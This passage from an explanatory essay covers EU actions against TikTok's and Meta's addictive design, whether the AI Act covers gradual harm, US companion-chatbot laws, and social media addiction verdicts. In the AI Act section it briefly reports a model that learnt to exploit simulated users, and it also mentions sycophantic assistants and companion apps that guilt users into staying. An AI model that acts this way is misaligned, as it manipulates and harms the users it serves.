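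| 10 July | Instagram and Facebook | Addictive design | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, make the recommendations less engagement-oriented |
| 6 November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" of similar, potentially harmful videos | Give more weight to stated preferences, stop using watch time to choose videos |

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) objects that TikTok disregarded how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) makes a similar objection about night-time use. An hour that a 13-year-old spends on an app at two in the morning raises engagement as much as any other hour, but the Commission wants companies to also treat it as a warning. It also considers the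 companies' existing time limits too easy to dismiss and their parental controls too demanding for many parents.

The November findings go further, because they concern the metric itself. ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*, a Czech news report, describes the Commission's view that pressing "not interested" may not change a user's feed, because the algorithm prioritises watch time. Someone who asks for fewer videos about dieting but watches the next one to the end may therefore get more of them. The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users say and to stop counting how long they watch. Stated preferences have faults too, but here TikTok already has the user's stated preference and gives more weight to her behaviour.

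TikTok rejected both sets of findings. It called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In November it told Reuters that the Commission had distorted how the platform works and that users have direct control over what they see (Cybernews, *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*).

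By mid-November 2026, none of these three cases had led to a final decision. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of $186 billion in 2025, which would make its maximum fine about $11 billion.

A fine is probably still some way off. Julian Morgan notes in *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the Commission took about 17 months to go from preliminary findings to a decision in its case against X. At that pace, it would decide on TikTok's addictive design in July 2027, on Meta's in December 2027 and on rabbit holes in April 2028, and appeals could take years more. A child who was 11 when the Commission opened the Meta case in May 2024 would be at least 14 at the decision.

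Morgan also doubts that the findings would survive in court. A penalty requires a rule clear enough for a company to know in advance what it has to do, and neither autoplay nor infinite scroll appears in the Act. The Commission could have issued guidelines on addictive design first, as it did on protecting minors, but it has not. He thinks the findings are really an opening offer in a negotiation over voluntary changes.

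His objection is stronger against the specific remedies than against the cases as a whole. The Act's preamble refers to interface designs that may stimulate behavioural addictions, and Article 35 lists changes to design and recommendation systems as possible measures. Meta and TikTok could therefore foresee that they would have to deal with addictive design, though perhaps not that they would have to turn autoplay off by default.

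Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, wants binding design rules instead of case-by-case repairs. The Commission is preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which may require companies to let people switch off autoplay and infinite scroll. Clear rules would be easier to enforce, but they can ban only features already recognised as harmful. A general duty to assess risks can also cover features not yet invented.

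### Does gradual harm count under the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places a similar duty on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, the kind behind assistants such as ChatGPT. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

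The Act's definition of systemic risk is broad enough to include gradual harm, because it covers foreseeable negative effects on public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. But the risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and many progress traps may not meet this condition. For example, the model that learnt to exploit simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiment had only eight billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion words or word fragments. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each of these, or about 7 × 10²³ in total, roughly a fourteenth of the threshold. A developer could also argue that flattery is a fault of training and has little to do with advanced capabilities.

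A 2025 code of practice explains how developers can comply and requires every signatory to examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting what people believe or do, through persuasion or deception that targets large populations or important decision-makers. An assistant that is merely sycophantic does not do this strategically. The code mentions public mental health among the other risks that developers should consider, but lets them decide whether their model poses a systemic risk of that kind.

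Incident reports are unlikely to fill the gap. Developers have to report deaths and serious harm to health, which would cover a suicide connected with a chatbot but not a slight increase in loneliness among millions of users. The Act also bans manipulative AI techniques that distort people's behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A regulator could try to apply this ban to companion apps that make users feel guilty about leaving, but would have to show that the harm is significant.

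### Rules for companion chatbots

American states have written narrower laws for companion chatbots. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires the operator to make clear that the chatbot is not a person if a user might reasonably think it is. The operator may not offer the chatbot without a procedure for responding to talk of suicide, including referral to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

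New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for suicidal users and regular reminders that the chatbot is not human. Both laws address a danger that lawsuits had already made public. Their safeguards apply when a user is already in distress or has been talking for hours, and they do not change what companies train their chatbots to maximise.

An earlier version of California's SB 243 would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other techniques that encourage people to use a chatbot more, and would have required outside audits, but the legislature removed both provisions. It also passed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots away from children if they could foreseeably encourage self-harm or put agreeing with the child before accuracy or safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because he thought it might amount to a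 ban on chatbots for minors. Of these measures, AB 1064 came closest to a rule against sycophancy, but it is unclear how a developer could have shown that its chatbot complied.

SB 243's one provision for revealing harm requires operators, from July 2027, to report every year how often they referred users to a crisis service. As with incident registers, the figures would be much more informative if operators also had to report how many people use their chatbots and for how long.

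### The Los Angeles verdict

Lawsuits, by contrast, require a plaintiff to show that a product has already injured her. The first social media addiction case to reach a jury concerned a 20-year-old woman from Chico, California, whom the court identified as KGM or Kaley. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. She testified that she withdrew from her family and friends, ran to the school bathroom to check her likes, and developed depression and a distorted image of her body. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled before the trial.

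Section 230 of a 1996 American law protects companies from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers therefore focused on infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters, which the companies had designed themselves. They showed the jury internal Meta documents, one of which said that to "win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram required users to be at least 13.

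Mark Zuckerberg answered by asking why people would keep using a product if they were not having a good experience. This again relies on revealed preferences, an argument that is weakest when the case is about compulsive use.

The companies argued that nobody has proved social media causes mental illness. They pointed to medical records of emotional and physical abuse at home, and noted that Kaley's therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems. Google added that YouTube is a streaming service and not a social network.

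On 25 March 2026, after a five-week trial, the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in the plaintiff's harm. It did not have to decide whether the apps were the only cause, or even the main one. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta is liable for 70% of the total, or $4.2 million, and YouTube for the remaining $1.8 million.

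Both companies asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl for a new trial, and she refused in early June. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July and repeated that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app" (Los Angeles Times, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). YouTube filed its own notice less than a week later (AP, 2026). The companies will give their full arguments in later filings.

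The verdict is a jury's conclusion about one woman, so it adds little to the evidence about teenagers in general. It could have a much larger legal effect, because the court chose the case as a test for about 2,000 others. If a tenth of those plaintiffs won the same amount, the companies would owe $1.2 billion in total.

Even sums of that size may deter companies less than they seem to, because companies pay them so late. Suppose a feature has a 30% chance of leading to a $1 billion judgment in ten years. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected cost is equivalent to about $116 million today. If the feature brings in $150 million in its first year, a company that considers only money will launch it.

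Lawsuits can also discourage companies from studying the harm their products cause, since a jury may see the results. In November 2025, Reuters reported on court filings in which American school districts said Meta had stopped a study after people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression and loneliness. Meta replied that the study's method was flawed. Whatever Meta's reason for stopping, a company that never runs such a study has no findings to disclose in court. A legal duty to assess risks can counteract this incentive, provided that regulators reject assessments without measurements.

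### The New Mexico verdict

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta. The state had sued under its consumer protection law, and the jury found that Meta had misled the public about the safety of its platforms and failed to protect children from sexual predators. Meta said it would appeal.

The New Mexico verdict provides much less support than the other for the claim that optimising engagement harms users, although news reports often mention the two together. The predators were pursuing aims of their own, and the jury punished Meta for misleading the public about the danger. In a second phase, due to start in May 2026, a judge was to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance. The state's attorney general planned to ask for an order forcing Meta to make its apps safer, which could affect more children than the penalty.

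### Is liability for design liability for speech?

Throughout the Los Angeles trial, the companies' lawyers objected that the evidence was straying into what other people had posted. The objection is a serious one, because infinite scroll does harm only if the posts are worth scrolling through. Punishing a company for the feed may therefore amount to punishing it for the posts. The company's safest response would be to remove lawful material on subjects such as depression, including posts that help people. American courts also give some protection to a company's choice of what to show. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and ranking of posts under its own content standards as a form of expression.

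Supporters of design liability reply that many features can be judged without reading a single post. For example, a notification at three in the morning can wake a child regardless of its content. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snapchat over a filter that displayed the user's speed, after their sons had died in a car crash at more than 100 miles an hour. The parents claimed that the filter encouraged users to drive fast, and this claim did not depend on whether the boys had sent any messages.

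The Supreme Court also left open whether the same protection applies to an algorithm that responds only to what users do, without any standards of its own. A ranking based purely on engagement largely fits that description, though real feeds also apply rules about content. Companies that claim their rankings as speech also risk losing the protection of Section 230. In a 2024 case about a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended a video of a choking challenge, another appeals court ruled that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect it. Other courts have taken the opposite view.

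Courts have also begun to treat individual features differently. *August & September 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) reports that a federal appeals court let California's law on addictive feeds for minors take effect while an industry group challenges it. The court blocked one provision, which would have hidden like counts from minors by default. Cases about chatbots are newer. In May 2025, the judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The case settled, so no higher court reviewed her decision.

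The strength of the objection depends on the remedy. It is weak against turning off autoplay or pausing notifications at night, but much stronger against an order to recommend fewer videos about self-harm, because someone has to decide which videos those are and could mistakenly hide a post by someone who has recovered. Yet recommending such material is also the most serious harm on record. The Commission's demand that TikTok stop using watch time avoids part of this difficulty, because it would change the metric for all videos, whatever their subject.
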